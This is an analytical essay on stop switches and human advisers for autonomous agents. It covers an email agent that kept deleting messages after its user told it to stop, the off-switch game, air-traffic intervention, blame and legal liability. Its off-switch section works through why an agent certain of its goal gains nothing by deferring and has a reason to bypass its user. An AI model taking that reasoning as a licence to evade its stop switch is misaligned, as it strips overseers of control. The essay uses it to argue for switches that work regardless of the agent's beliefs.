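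OpenClaw had a stop switch that worked through chat, but Yue's messages did not trigger it. The software around the language model checked each message for stop commands before passing it to the model. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the code, shows that the software had recognised a command only if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six single words, including "stop" and "abort". By that rule, "stop" alone should have ended the run, but the software treated "STOP OPENCLAW" as ordinary conversation. OpenClaw's (2026) release notes for version 2026.2.24 show that the developers then added phrases matching all three of Yue's messages.

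An ordinary message takes effect more slowly, if at all. In the default mode that OpenClaw now documents, a message sent during a run reaches the model only after the agent has finished its current batch of tool calls, and the model then decides what to do about it. Even the switch does not cover commands that continue in the background. OpenClaw's *FAQ* tells users to ask the agent to end those, so stopping them again depends on a request.

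### The off-switch game

There is no sign that Yue's agent was trying to avoid being stopped. In theory, though, an agent could have a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve its goal once it is turned off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when an agent would do better to leave the switch alone.

In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person, where U is positive if the action would help them and negative if it would harm them. The robot aims for the best result for the person but is unsure what U is. It can act at once, which is worth the average of U over the robot's beliefs, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. It can also propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

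If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, the robot's gain from leaving the decision to the person is:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the average value of leaving the decision to the person. The second is the value of the robot's better alternative, which is to act if the average of U is positive and switch off if it is negative. A person who never errs allows every good action and blocks every bad one, so the robot gets the benefits without the losses.

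Suppose an email agent might delete a batch of old messages. It estimates a 70% chance that this would save the user $20 worth of time, and a 30% chance that it would cost the user $30 because the batch includes something important. Deleting without asking is worth $14 − $9 = $5 on average. If the agent first asks a user who never makes mistakes, it deletes the batch only when that would save time, which is worth $14 on average. Asking therefore gains $9, which is the expected loss it avoids.

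Now suppose the user gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The user then blocks some good deletions and allows some bad ones, and the gain falls to $6.70. The table shows what happens as the agent becomes more certain that the user would want the deletion.

| Agent's belief that the deletion is good | Gain from asking a user who never errs | Gain if the user errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which the gain disappears |
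|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $9.00 | $6.70 | 39% |
| 95% | $1.50 | −$0.55 | 7.3% |
| 99% | $0.30 | −$1.71 | 1.5% |
| 100% | None | −$2.00 | 0% |

An agent that is certain what to do gains nothing by asking the user, and any chance of a wrong answer gives it a reason to bypass them. If the user answered at random, asking would never be better than the agent's best alternative, however unsure the agent was.

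A fixed error rate keeps the arithmetic simple, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how quickly the chance of permission rises as the action becomes more valuable, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and the person's choices closely follow the action's value. The second term is the expected loss from being overruled if the person's decision were unrelated to that value.

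An off switch can therefore be a bad idea when the person holding it is a poor judge of when to use it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has a clear objective and the toddler would not know when to stop it, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red stop button.

Designers could make an agent more willing to defer by making it less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent is less useful when it is less certain than its evidence justifies, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original assumptions about beliefs and human error as unrealistic in most cases, so it extends the results to any beliefs and any pattern of error.

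The game gives designers a reason to build agents that are unsure what people want, but it gives less reason to trust an agent to keep its own switch working. As agents get better at predicting what users want, they gain less by asking, and users gain less by checking them. An agent that is wrongly certain calculates no gain from being stopped, even though stopping it could prevent serious harm. The obedience model described earlier is similarly weak because a robot with a bad model of its user overrules good orders. A switch that works regardless of what the agent believes protects against this error.

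### When nobody answers

In the off-switch game, the person always answers and waiting does no harm. In practice, an adviser may say nothing because they see no problem, they haven't read the message or the connection has failed. The agent often can't tell which, so its designers have to choose what it does when it gets no reply.

Suppose an agent goes ahead unless its user objects within a minute. If the user would refuse 80% of bad actions but reads only 60% of notices in time, they would stop 48% of the bad actions. An approval prompt with no time limit would stop 80%, but good actions would also have to wait until the user read the prompt.

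In the email example, asking a perfect user was worth $14 on average and proceeding without asking was worth $5. If each hour of delay costs $2, asking is better only when the answer comes within four and a half hours.

The agent may have a third option, which is to move to a state that is safe whether or not anyone replies. An email agent, for example, could move the messages to a folder from which the user can restore them. Suppose moving them is worth $18 if the user wanted them gone and costs $3 if the user has to put them back. Moving them without an answer is then worth $11.70 on average, which is better than asking if the user takes more than about 70 minutes to reply.

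Retreating is especially useful when stopping is itself dangerous. The table gives some examples.

| Task | If the agent waits | If it proceeds | If it retreats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting old emails | The inbox stays full | It may delete something the user needs | It moves the emails to a folder where the user can recover them |
| Crossing a junction with dark traffic lights | It may block other vehicles | It may miss a police officer's signal | It pulls over before the junction |
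| Driving a truck towards a freeway closure | It may stop in fast traffic | It may enter the closed area | It leaves the freeway |
| Moving records between databases | The records stay split between the two | It may spread an error | It restores the original database |

Stopping the agent is safe in the email task because the messages stay where they are. In the other tasks, conditions keep changing after the agent stops, or it leaves something half finished. For example, shutting down an agent halfway through moving customer records may leave a company unable to use either database. Designers of a stop switch therefore have to decide what state it should leave the system in, as well as how fast it should stop the agent.

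Robotaxis and driverless trucks mostly try to stop somewhere safe when they lose contact with their advisers, but they rely on the same driving system that requested help. A truck that has misread a road closure might also misread the shoulder where it is going to stop.

### Air traffic controllers who step in only when needed

A person who can stop an agent also has to decide when to do it. This is easy if the agent asks first, but much harder under management by exception, where the agent carries on until the person objects. Management by exception began in business, where Frederick Taylor recommended in 1911 that managers receive only short summaries in which an assistant had already marked the unusual results.

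In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed something similar for air traffic. Pilots would choose their own routes and keep their aircraft apart, and controllers would intervene only in exceptional cases. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, tested how this might work. They brought together four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher, gave them mock handbook pages with the new rules, and showed them a map of a future radar display.

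Dekker and Woods describe an incident in which two streams of traffic were about to cross when one aircraft lost its radio. It had just reported starting to climb, and its altitude reporting had also failed, so the controllers did not know how high it was. They also did not know whether it would head for its home base or the nearest suitable airport.

One controller wanted to take control of all incoming aircraft immediately and keep them five miles apart. Others objected that this would cause "a mad scramble" and might use twice the space needed. They considered having every pilot announce each manoeuvre, but a controller dealing with an emergency could not listen to them all. Taking control of only the leading aircraft could make things worse, because nobody knew what those behind would do. A general warning would not have helped much, because the controllers could not tell pilots where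 the silent aircraft was going.

The group did not agree on any of these plans. In the end, one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another suggested that the incoming pilots would see the aircraft better on their own displays.

Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Controllers who intervene early don't yet know which aircraft are in danger, so they must restrict many of them on little evidence. Waiting for better evidence leaves little time to give detailed instructions to a few aircraft, while others nearby continue to choose their own routes. Experience may not help, because a successful early intervention removes the evidence of whether it was necessary.

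An alarm does not remove the dilemma either, because someone has to set the level at which it sounds, and it will tend to sound before the controller can see a problem or after the problem is hard to fix. Dekker and Woods would prefer the machine to report continuously how much difficulty it is having, so that the controller can ask questions and prepare to step in.

This was an exploratory study of a few people discussing a still image, so it cannot show how often controllers would fail. But the participants were experienced and had no strict time limit, which should have made the decision easier than in a real emergency. Dekker and Woods found the same trade-offs in other sessions, with problems such as thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure. They also cite a 1976 report on automated steel plants, where supervisors often let faults grow because they did not know how stepping in would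 affect the machine's attempt to correct them.

Yue faced a simpler version of the problem. Her first message asked what the agent was doing, and it kept deleting emails while she tried to find out. She had good reason to intervene early, because a needless pause would have done little harm. A controller who stops the wrong aircraft, or a remote assistant who stops a car in the wrong place, can do much more damage.

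Remote assistants who respond only to requests avoid this dilemma, but the car then faces it when deciding whether to ask for help. If the threshold for asking is too low, the car sends many needless requests, and if it is too high, the assistant may join with little time left to help. A car that reported growing difficulty before it needed an answer would give the assistant more warning, but someone would have to monitor those reports.

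### Moving a stuck car from a distance

As mentioned earlier, Tesla and Waymo keep a small amount of direct control for cases where advice fails. The table compares their tools.

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Moving a car out of a bad position after all other measures have failed | Moving a stopped car from the adjacent lane of a fast road fully onto the shoulder |
| Maximum speed | 10 mph | 2 mph |
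| What the person does | Takes temporary direct control | Prompts the car to move a short distance at fixed steering angles |
| When it can start | When the car is moving at 2 mph or less | When the car has stopped |
| Use | In rare cases | Never outside training, as of February 2026 |

Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road is evidence that a stopped car is not always safe. At the tool's limit of 2 mph, a car needs about 17 seconds to travel 15 metres, but the low speed also reduces the effect of network delay. With a delay of 150 milliseconds in each direction, Waymo's median for its American centres, the car travels about 27 centimetres before an operator's response to an image can reach it. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the same delay would allow about 1.3 metres. Tesla's letter does not give the company's own delay.

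Tesla's operators have other tools to try before they drive a car themselves. Steakley wrote that they can move it a short way forwards or backwards, lock or unlock its doors, change its destination and restart its systems. Before allowing direct control, the car checks the quality of the connection and whether its own systems are working, and it can block access. An operator could therefore be unable to take control when the car's own system is at fault, which may be when they most need to.

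Both tools help a person move a car that has stopped or almost stopped, but they don't let someone elsewhere halt a car that is driving through a red light at 30 mph. On public roads, "last resort" therefore mostly means recovering a stuck vehicle, whereas for a software agent it means ending harmful activity.

### Weighing a last-resort power

The best argument for a stop switch is that an agent that doesn't recognise its mistake will not ask for advice, and may not act on advice it is sent. Yue could see what was going wrong and knew what she wanted, but she had no control until she could close the program. For cars, the argument is mainly about recovery, because remote driving can avoid sending someone out to a stuck car, though it might not free cars that are blocking one another.

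One risk is that the wrong person will use the power to stop an agent. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026) reports that people without authorisation could trigger OpenClaw's stop phrases, and rates the flaw as medium severity. Halting an email agent may cause only a delay, but someone who could halt 3,000 robotaxis at once could block a city's streets, and someone who could drive them could do more harm. Tesla reduces this risk by restricting the speed of remote driving and requiring operators to log in with a hardware device. Aurora avoids it by not building remote control into its trucks, but this means it cannot move one from a distance.

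People authorised to stop an agent also make mistakes. Suppose a robotaxi service with 400,000 rides a week gives its staff an emergency stop. If one ride in 100,000 needs it and staff use it needlessly on one ride in 10,000, they will make 4 useful stops and 40 needless ones each week. The emergency stop is worthwhile only if each useful stop prevents more than ten times the harm that a needless one causes. That is likely if a needless stop means pulling over to the kerb, but much less likely if it means braking in a freeway lane. A command that sends the car to a safe place would therefore usually be better than one that stops it where it is.

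A remote stop would also help little if nobody was watching. Waymo's assistants see a car only after it has sent a request, so they could not stop one that made a mistake without requesting help. Having staff watch every car would bring back the long, uneventful monitoring that people do badly. Riders are better placed to notice trouble, and Tesla lets them request help and talk to an operator, who could then act on what they report.

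The case for a switch is much stronger for software agents that delete files, send messages or spend money. The user is often already watching, a needless stop usually delays the work by a few minutes, and the harm can be permanent. A gate is still useful because it can prevent the first bad deletion, whereas a switch only prevents later ones. But a gate fails if its designers leave out an important kind of action or the user approves a harmful one, so users need a switch as well.

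That switch has to work from wherever the user gives instructions, and it should not require an exact phrase that a frightened person might forget. OpenClaw's longer list of phrases is an improvement, but OpenClaw still ignores a stop phrase inside a longer sentence. This keeps "don't stop" from ending the run, but "please stop deleting my emails" would also reach the agent as a request. A button in the chat window would avoid the ambiguity. To stop background commands too, the button would have to end them directly instead of relying on the agent.

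## Who is morally responsible when an advised agent errs?

An adviser who cannot stop an agent may still be blamed for what it does, but playing a part in the harm is not enough to deserve blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a scientist holding a glass tube of poison. If she drops it because a fly gets in her eye, she causes her colleagues' deaths but is not to blame for them, though she would be if she dropped it on purpose.

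Blame usually also requires control and knowledge. The person must have been able to choose differently, and must have known, or had a duty to know, what might follow. A driver who runs a red light and causes a crash is still to blame even if they never learned the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it.

An adviser controls the advice they give but does not directly control the agent's actions. Their responsibility for an agent's error therefore depends on whether they could have given better advice, whether that advice would have changed what the agent did, and whether they should have known that the advice they gave was wrong.

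### Four ways an advised agent can go wrong

An agent can follow bad advice, refuse good advice, take a bad action that someone approved, or make a mistake without asking anyone. The table shows what the people involved could typically have known and changed. The company that operates a software agent may be the user's employer.

| What went wrong | Adviser | Operating company | Designer |
|---|---|---|---|
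| The agent followed bad advice | Could have looked more carefully or admitted being unsure, if the display and the time allowed | Could have measured how often advisers get each kind of question wrong, and given them more time | Could have made the question clearer, or made the agent require more evidence before a dangerous action |
| The agent refused good advice | Knew what to do but could only repeat the advice or report the problem | Could have noticed earlier refusals and sent someone to the scene | Could have tested whether the agent accepts good advice as well as whether it rejects bad advice |
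| The adviser approved a bad action | Could have refused, if the prompt showed enough to reveal the harm | Could have cut the number of prompts and allowed time to read them | Could have made the prompt show the action's consequences, or blocked the action |
| The agent did not ask for advice | Knew nothing about it and could change nothing | Could have searched its records for mistakes the agent made without asking | Could have made the agent ask sooner |

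The same wrong answer can be the fault of different people. Suppose a remote assistant sees a blurred image of a bus and tells the car that the bus isn't loading pupils, when it is. If the assistant could have pressed a button marked "can't tell" but guessed instead, they deserve some blame. If the screen offered only "yes" and "no", the designer forced them to guess. If the button existed but the company marked down assistants who used it, the company is also at fault.

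When an agent refuses good advice, its adviser has usually done all they could. The first time a self-driving car refuses good advice to cross a solid line, perhaps nobody could have predicted it. But if the company's records already show 100 similar refusals, the company should have expected another.

Approving a bad action is harder to judge, because the approver often relies on information from the agent. The handbook chapter describes a soldier who sends a drone to find a terror suspect, reviews what it reports and orders it to fire. The drone kills the wrong person because of a manufacturing defect. The chapter argues that the soldier is still partly responsible, but less so than if they had shot the wrong person with a pistol. Someone who approves a coding agent's command on the basis of a misleading description is in a similar position. An approver who didn't read the description was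 careless, but their carelessness didn't change the outcome if the description would have misled them anyway.

An adviser whom the agent never consulted is not to blame for its mistake. But a user who turned off the agent's approval prompts chose not to be consulted, and is responsible because of that choice, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because they chose to drink.

### When nobody could have predicted the mistake

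Sometimes nobody seems to meet the conditions for blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this will happen more often as machines learn for themselves. Normally the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer for one that doesn't. The operator can control the machine because the manual describes what it will do. If the machine changes its behaviour while in use, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

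Matthias describes a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. The technician had too little control to be responsible, and no one else is responsible either. Matthias then imagines a vehicle that steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the technician can say they did not send it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap.

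The argument applies only partly to robotaxis. A company can test each software release before its cars use it, so the driving system does not have to change unpredictably on the road. But even a system that has stopped learning can be too complex for its designers to predict everything it will do.

A common reply is that people can be responsible for risks they knowingly take, even if they later lose control. The handbook chapter compares using autonomous machines to driving with epilepsy. If a driver knows they might have a seizure, drives anyway and injures a cyclist during one, they had no control over the car at that moment. They are still responsible because they weighed the risk and decided to drive. The chapter applies the same reasoning to the occupant of a self-driving car, who knows that such cars can hit cyclists.

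This is hard to accept when applied to a robotaxi passenger, who knows much less than the company about how the car fails and controls little besides the destination. The reply is more plausible for the company, which chose to put the cars on the road and can withdraw them. It is also more plausible for users of software agents, who often decide whether to run the agent and how much it may do alone, than for remote assistants, who answer questions from cars that would be on the road anyway.

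However, taking a known risk isn't always wrong. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the dangers. If it injures someone, the engineer is plainly to blame, even though nobody could have predicted exactly what it would do. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap could arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. He challenges those who worry about such gaps to explain when a machine's autonomy would excuse people who would otherwise be to blame.

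Suppose a company tests its self-driving cars thoroughly and they injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but one of them hits a cyclist because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found. Perhaps nobody is to blame. The same is true when a careful human driver hits a child who runs into the road, so this kind of gap in responsibility is not new. The new problem may be that outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company could have found the fault.

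### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, the part that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, and the companies and managers behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes were useless because a worker had left their valves closed two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of an important water level and had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third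 of the reactor core melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission criticised the plant's management, but also reported that the accident would have been minor without human failures. The operators did make it worse, but designers had given them misleading instruments, and managers had kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

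Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. A software error made the machine report that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians delivered it again. The press blamed the computer, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. According to Elish, the technicians escaped blame because they had no way of knowing about the fault, except from patients who felt pain, and because the accidents became public only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

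When an agent fails without asking for help, an adviser who can't act is less exposed to blame than a person at the controls. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, but attention soon turned to the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. A remote assistant who had received no request would have had no duty to watch the road or take over, and the company's records would show that no request was made.

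Advisers are more exposed to blame when their mistakes are recorded. Investigators may need months to understand why a driver failed to brake, but a wrong "No" or a click on "approve" looks like a complete explanation. Elish mentions a 2015 Tesla proposal that drivers "sign off" on each automatic lane change by using the turn signal. If the car then changed lanes into another vehicle, the record would include the driver's agreement, but perhaps not the sensors' failure to detect the other vehicle.

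A remote assistant has some protection because the public rarely learns their name. But the company controls most of the evidence, including records of what the assistant could see and how long they had to answer. It can use that evidence to defend the assistant or release only the assistant's wrong answer.

### How people divide the blame

Psychologists have studied how people divide blame by asking them to judge hypothetical accidents. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described cars with a main driver and a second driver who could intervene. Either driver could be a person or a machine, and in each story the car killed a pedestrian.

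If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. If the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, participants blamed the person more than the machine. In the first study, the person was rated about 17 points higher on a 100-point scale that combined blame and causal responsibility for the death. The difference persisted in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, but was only 2.6 points. These results are reliable evidence that people tend to blame the human more, but only weak evidence that the tendency is large.

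Awad and colleagues also found that participants blamed a machine less when it shared control of the car with a person than when machines did both jobs. This is less surprising given that, in the all-machine car, the machine also made the mistake that the person made in the shared car.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied blame for an AI system that hacks into bank accounts. About 160 people each read one of three versions of the story and rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100.

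| What the user told the AI to do | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Make money (the AI chose the method) | 50 | 74 |
| Neither (the AI chose the goal and the method) | 49 | 73 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever had chosen the harmful method. The experiment did not test the case of an approver, which falls between the first two rows because the AI proposes the method but the user agrees to it. In another version, participants saw the user as less of a cause when the story also mentioned the AI's developer. This suggests that a news report that mentions only a user and an agent could make the user seem more responsible.

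The experiment closest to approval is in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026). In it, 300 adults read a story about a legal recommendation that turned out badly because someone had given too little weight to mitigating evidence. In one version, the AI only searched and organised documents, and participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.6 out of 7 and the AI's at 2.0. When the AI did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming, the reviewer's rating fell to 3.9 and the AI's rose to 4.8.

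The participants held the reviewer less responsible when the reviewer had less control, so they did not make the reviewer a moral crumple zone. But they knew from the story exactly how little the reviewer did, a detail that the first reports of a real accident often leave out. The versions of the story also differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

Other results also conflict. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites an experiment in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI more if they think it has a humanlike mind, and warned that companies could use AI as a scapegoat. An adviser that cannot act still seems to receive some blame. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023) reversed the roles, with an AI assisting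 a human driver, and participants still held the AI responsible.

These experiments measure whom people blame, which may not be who deserves it. The meaning of the ratings is also uncertain. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who "blame" a car may want to punish its maker, or may mean only that the car caused the death, as a forest fire is to blame for driving people from their homes. The results help predict how the public or a jury might treat an adviser, but judging whether that treatment would be fair requires asking what the adviser could have known and done.

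### Owing an explanation, blame or money

"Responsible" can also mean that someone owes an explanation. Matthias distinguishes a person who should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs from one who deserves a reaction such as resentment or praise. Philosophers often call the first person answerable and the second, if the reaction is negative, blameworthy. Königs distinguishes a moral duty to compensate the victim from both blame and legal liability. If a careful owner's dog slips its lead and breaks a neighbour's window, the owner may owe the neighbour a new one without having done anything wrong.

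An adviser who is not to blame and owes no compensation can still owe an explanation. Suppose an assistant studies an image of a school bus for as long as the company allows and correctly reports that it shows no flashing lights. The lights are flashing, but a camera fault has hidden them, and the car passes the bus and injures a pupil. The assistant is not to blame, because they took proper care and could not have known about the fault. They should not have to pay compensation either, because the company chose to run the service, earns money from it and was responsible for the camera. But the assistant should still explain what they saw and why they answered as they did, because only they can give a first-hand account.

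That explanation could help prevent another injury. If the assistant says the lights looked dark, investigators will know to check the camera. An assistant who expects punishment for any wrong answer has a reason to say as little as possible, so a company that treats every explanation as a confession may never find the fault.

An assistant can explain why they said "No", but probably not why the car relied on one answer or why nobody noticed the faulty camera. The company owes the victim those explanations, even if it has already paid compensation. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow (2025) notes that people harmed by machines may want compensation, while people wronged by them may want to know who is to blame.

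The distinction also makes a responsibility gap less troubling. Even if nobody is to blame for an accident, someone can still explain it, compensate the victim and repair the machine. The handbook chapter adds that blame is not the only way to prevent a repeat or show respect for the dead, since engineers can often correct the fault and a funeral also honours the victim. It would be unjust to blame an assistant who did nothing wrong to satisfy a victim's family, even though they might reasonably want more than a repair and a ceremony.

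### Should blame match influence?

One way to protect advisers from unfair blame would be to blame each person in proportion to their influence over the outcome. This gives sensible results in some cases. An adviser the agent never consulted would get no blame, and one whose advice it nearly always ignored would get very little.

The principle that blame follows influence fails when an adviser's answer decides a rare case. Suppose a car makes 10,000 decisions in a day and asks an assistant for help with one of them, where it will do whatever the assistant says. The assistant has almost no influence over the day's driving but complete influence over that decision. Two assistants might both wrongly answer "No", one without looking at the image and the other after studying it carefully, because a camera fault hid the flashing lights. If blame follows influence over the whole day, both assistants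 escape it. If it follows influence over the one decision, both get all of it. Both results are wrong because they treat the assistants alike, when only the first was careless.

Matching blame to influence would also reward inattention. A user who approves every action has no influence by the responsibility formula described earlier, because the outcome is always what the agent proposed. But that user could have refused, and the influence a person could have had matters more than the influence they used. If the prompt clearly showed that the agent was about to delete the company's only backup, the user is to blame for approving it, no matter how rarely they refuse anything.

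One person's fault also does not reduce the blame that others deserve. The handbook chapter discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had not fitted a warning light. Each was at fault, and the designers' mistake did not make it any more acceptable to leave the doors open. In the same way, an assistant's careless guess does not excuse a company that gave them too little time to look.

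## How the law divides liability

Courts dealt with advisers who leave the controls to someone else long before driverless cars existed. A marine pilot boards a ship near a port and uses local knowledge to guide it in or out, while the ship's master keeps command. Many ports require ships to take a pilot. If the pilot's advice is bad and the ship hits something, a court may have to decide whether the shipowner, the pilot or the port should pay.

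### Ships, masters and pilots

Under Britain's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1894*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, shipowners and masters were not liable for damage caused by a pilot they were legally required to take. Parliament reversed this in the *Pilotage Act, 1913*, which from 1918 at the latest made them as liable as if they had chosen to take the pilot. Section 16 of the Pilotage Act 1987, in *Part II General Provisions Concerning Pilotage*, keeps the newer rule by providing that compulsory pilotage does not affect the liability of the owner or master.

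An owner who has paid may try to recover the money from the pilot's employer. The owners of the *Cavendish* did so after their ship struck a navigation mark in the Thames with a compulsory pilot aboard. The court assumed that the pilot had been negligent but dismissed their claim against the Port of London Authority, according to the CML CMI Database. Employers are usually liable for their staff's negligence, but the court held that the authority was not vicariously liable for the pilot's. Standard Club (2016), a marine insurer, warned that owners can recover significant sums from ports in very few countries.

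In the American cases, liability depends on whom the injured party sues. In *The China*, a steamship left New York with a pilot whom state law required it to take. The pilot directed every manoeuvre before a collision, and the crew had done nothing wrong. Maritime law lets a claimant proceed against a ship itself, which a court can seize and sell. The U.S. Supreme Court held the ship liable, partly because a pilot would often be unable to pay for the damage. Ballotpedia's *THE CHINA (1869)* records the decision date as 25 January 1869, though lawyers often date the case to 1868, after the Court's term.

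In *Homer Ramsdell Transportation Company v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique* (1901), the claimant sued the shipowner in an ordinary action for damages. The Court held that the owner was not liable for harm caused only by a compulsory pilot's negligence.

These cases favour making robotaxi companies pay for their assistants' mistakes. The shipowner's best excuse was that the law had forced it to take the pilot. A robotaxi company chooses its assistants, or the contractor that chooses them, and decides how to train them and how much time they get to answer. It is also much more likely than an assistant to have the money to pay damages.

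A robotaxi has no equivalent of the ship's master, a trained person on the bridge who can overrule a pilot who is plainly wrong. A court can ask whether the master should have done so. In a robotaxi, software decides whether to accept the advice, and a court cannot find software careless. The court has to ask whether a company designed and tested the software properly, and a failure to do so is harder for an injured person to prove. Pilots also often do more than advise. The pilot of the *China* was directing the ship, whereas a remote assistant may only answer a question.

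### Germany's Technical Supervisor

Germany has written a role much like the adviser's into its Road Traffic Act. Since July 2021, sections 1d to 1l have allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas if each has a Technical Supervisor. In *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), the German parliament's research service quotes the legal definition of the supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve driving manoeuvres for it. The government explained in its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), that an institution could not hold the role because its internal organisation might interfere with the duties.

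The procedure resembles management by consent. When a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first enter a safe state. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor must assess the proposal and approve it if appropriate, after which the vehicle carries it out. The bill's examples are crossing a junction where the light is stuck on red and using the oncoming lane to get round a crashed car.

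Under German law, a supervisor may also specify a manoeuvre, but the vehicle must check it and refuse if it would endanger anyone. The American companies say their cars already do this. German law also makes the consequence of a supervisor's answer clearer than it was in Austin. A car that had stopped for a school bus would propose driving past it, so the supervisor would know what they were agreeing to.

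The supervisor and the passengers can deactivate the vehicle at any time. Under an amendment set out in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zum autonomen Fahren* (2021), the vehicle must then stop in the safest place possible and turn on its hazard lights. The government considered the power to deactivate the vehicle necessary to comply with the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty.

The supervisor has the power to stop the vehicle but no duty to watch it. The *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, 2024) describes the supervisor as "not a substitute for the driver", and one supervisor may look after several vehicles. The vehicle has to alert the supervisor when it needs a decision.

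An injured person would usually claim first against the vehicle's holder, the person or company that keeps and runs it. The holder is strictly liable, so the injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless, and a technical fault is normally no excuse. According to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, this liability is capped at €10 million for personal injury and €2 million for property damage. The injured person can also claim directly from the holder's insurer.

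The supervisor is in a better legal position than a human driver. German law presumes that a driver who causes harm was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise, but it makes no such presumption about a supervisor. The supervisor is liable only under general tort law, which covers wrongful harm outside a contract, according to the law firm Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021). The injured person would have to prove that the supervisor negligently broke a duty. Under the bill, a holder who delegates the supervisor's tasks is normally also responsible for the fault of the person who performs them.

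The supervisor's mistake may therefore matter little to the injured person but a great deal to the companies. After paying, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that such claims often fail because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the data. The supervisor's conduct would also matter to someone whose losses exceeded the cap on strict liability, because negligence claims have no such cap.

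These rules have hardly been tested. On 27 April 2026 the federal motor authority told the research service that no vehicle in Germany yet had a Level 4 operating permit, though trials were under way.

### Britain and California

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts the main duties on companies. An "authorised self-driving entity" must ensure that a vehicle continues to meet the legal standard for driving itself, and journeys with nobody in charge on board need a licensed operator. It is an offence for these companies to withhold safety information from regulators or to give them false safety information.

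The Act also limits what an adviser can do. A vehicle counts as travelling autonomously only if no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately in the driving. If an assistant watched a car in order to brake in an emergency, the car would not count as travelling autonomously. The BSI's definition of remote assistance makes a similar distinction.

Under a separate British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, which could include the manufacturer or a firm that supplied remote assistants. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the 2024 Act in full in the second half of 2027.

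When California first allowed companies to test cars with nobody inside, in 2018, it required a communication link to a "remote operator", defined as a licensed person who engages and monitors the vehicle. Assistants who only answer requests fit that definition poorly. The rules also governed who could test a car and did not settle who should pay after a crash.

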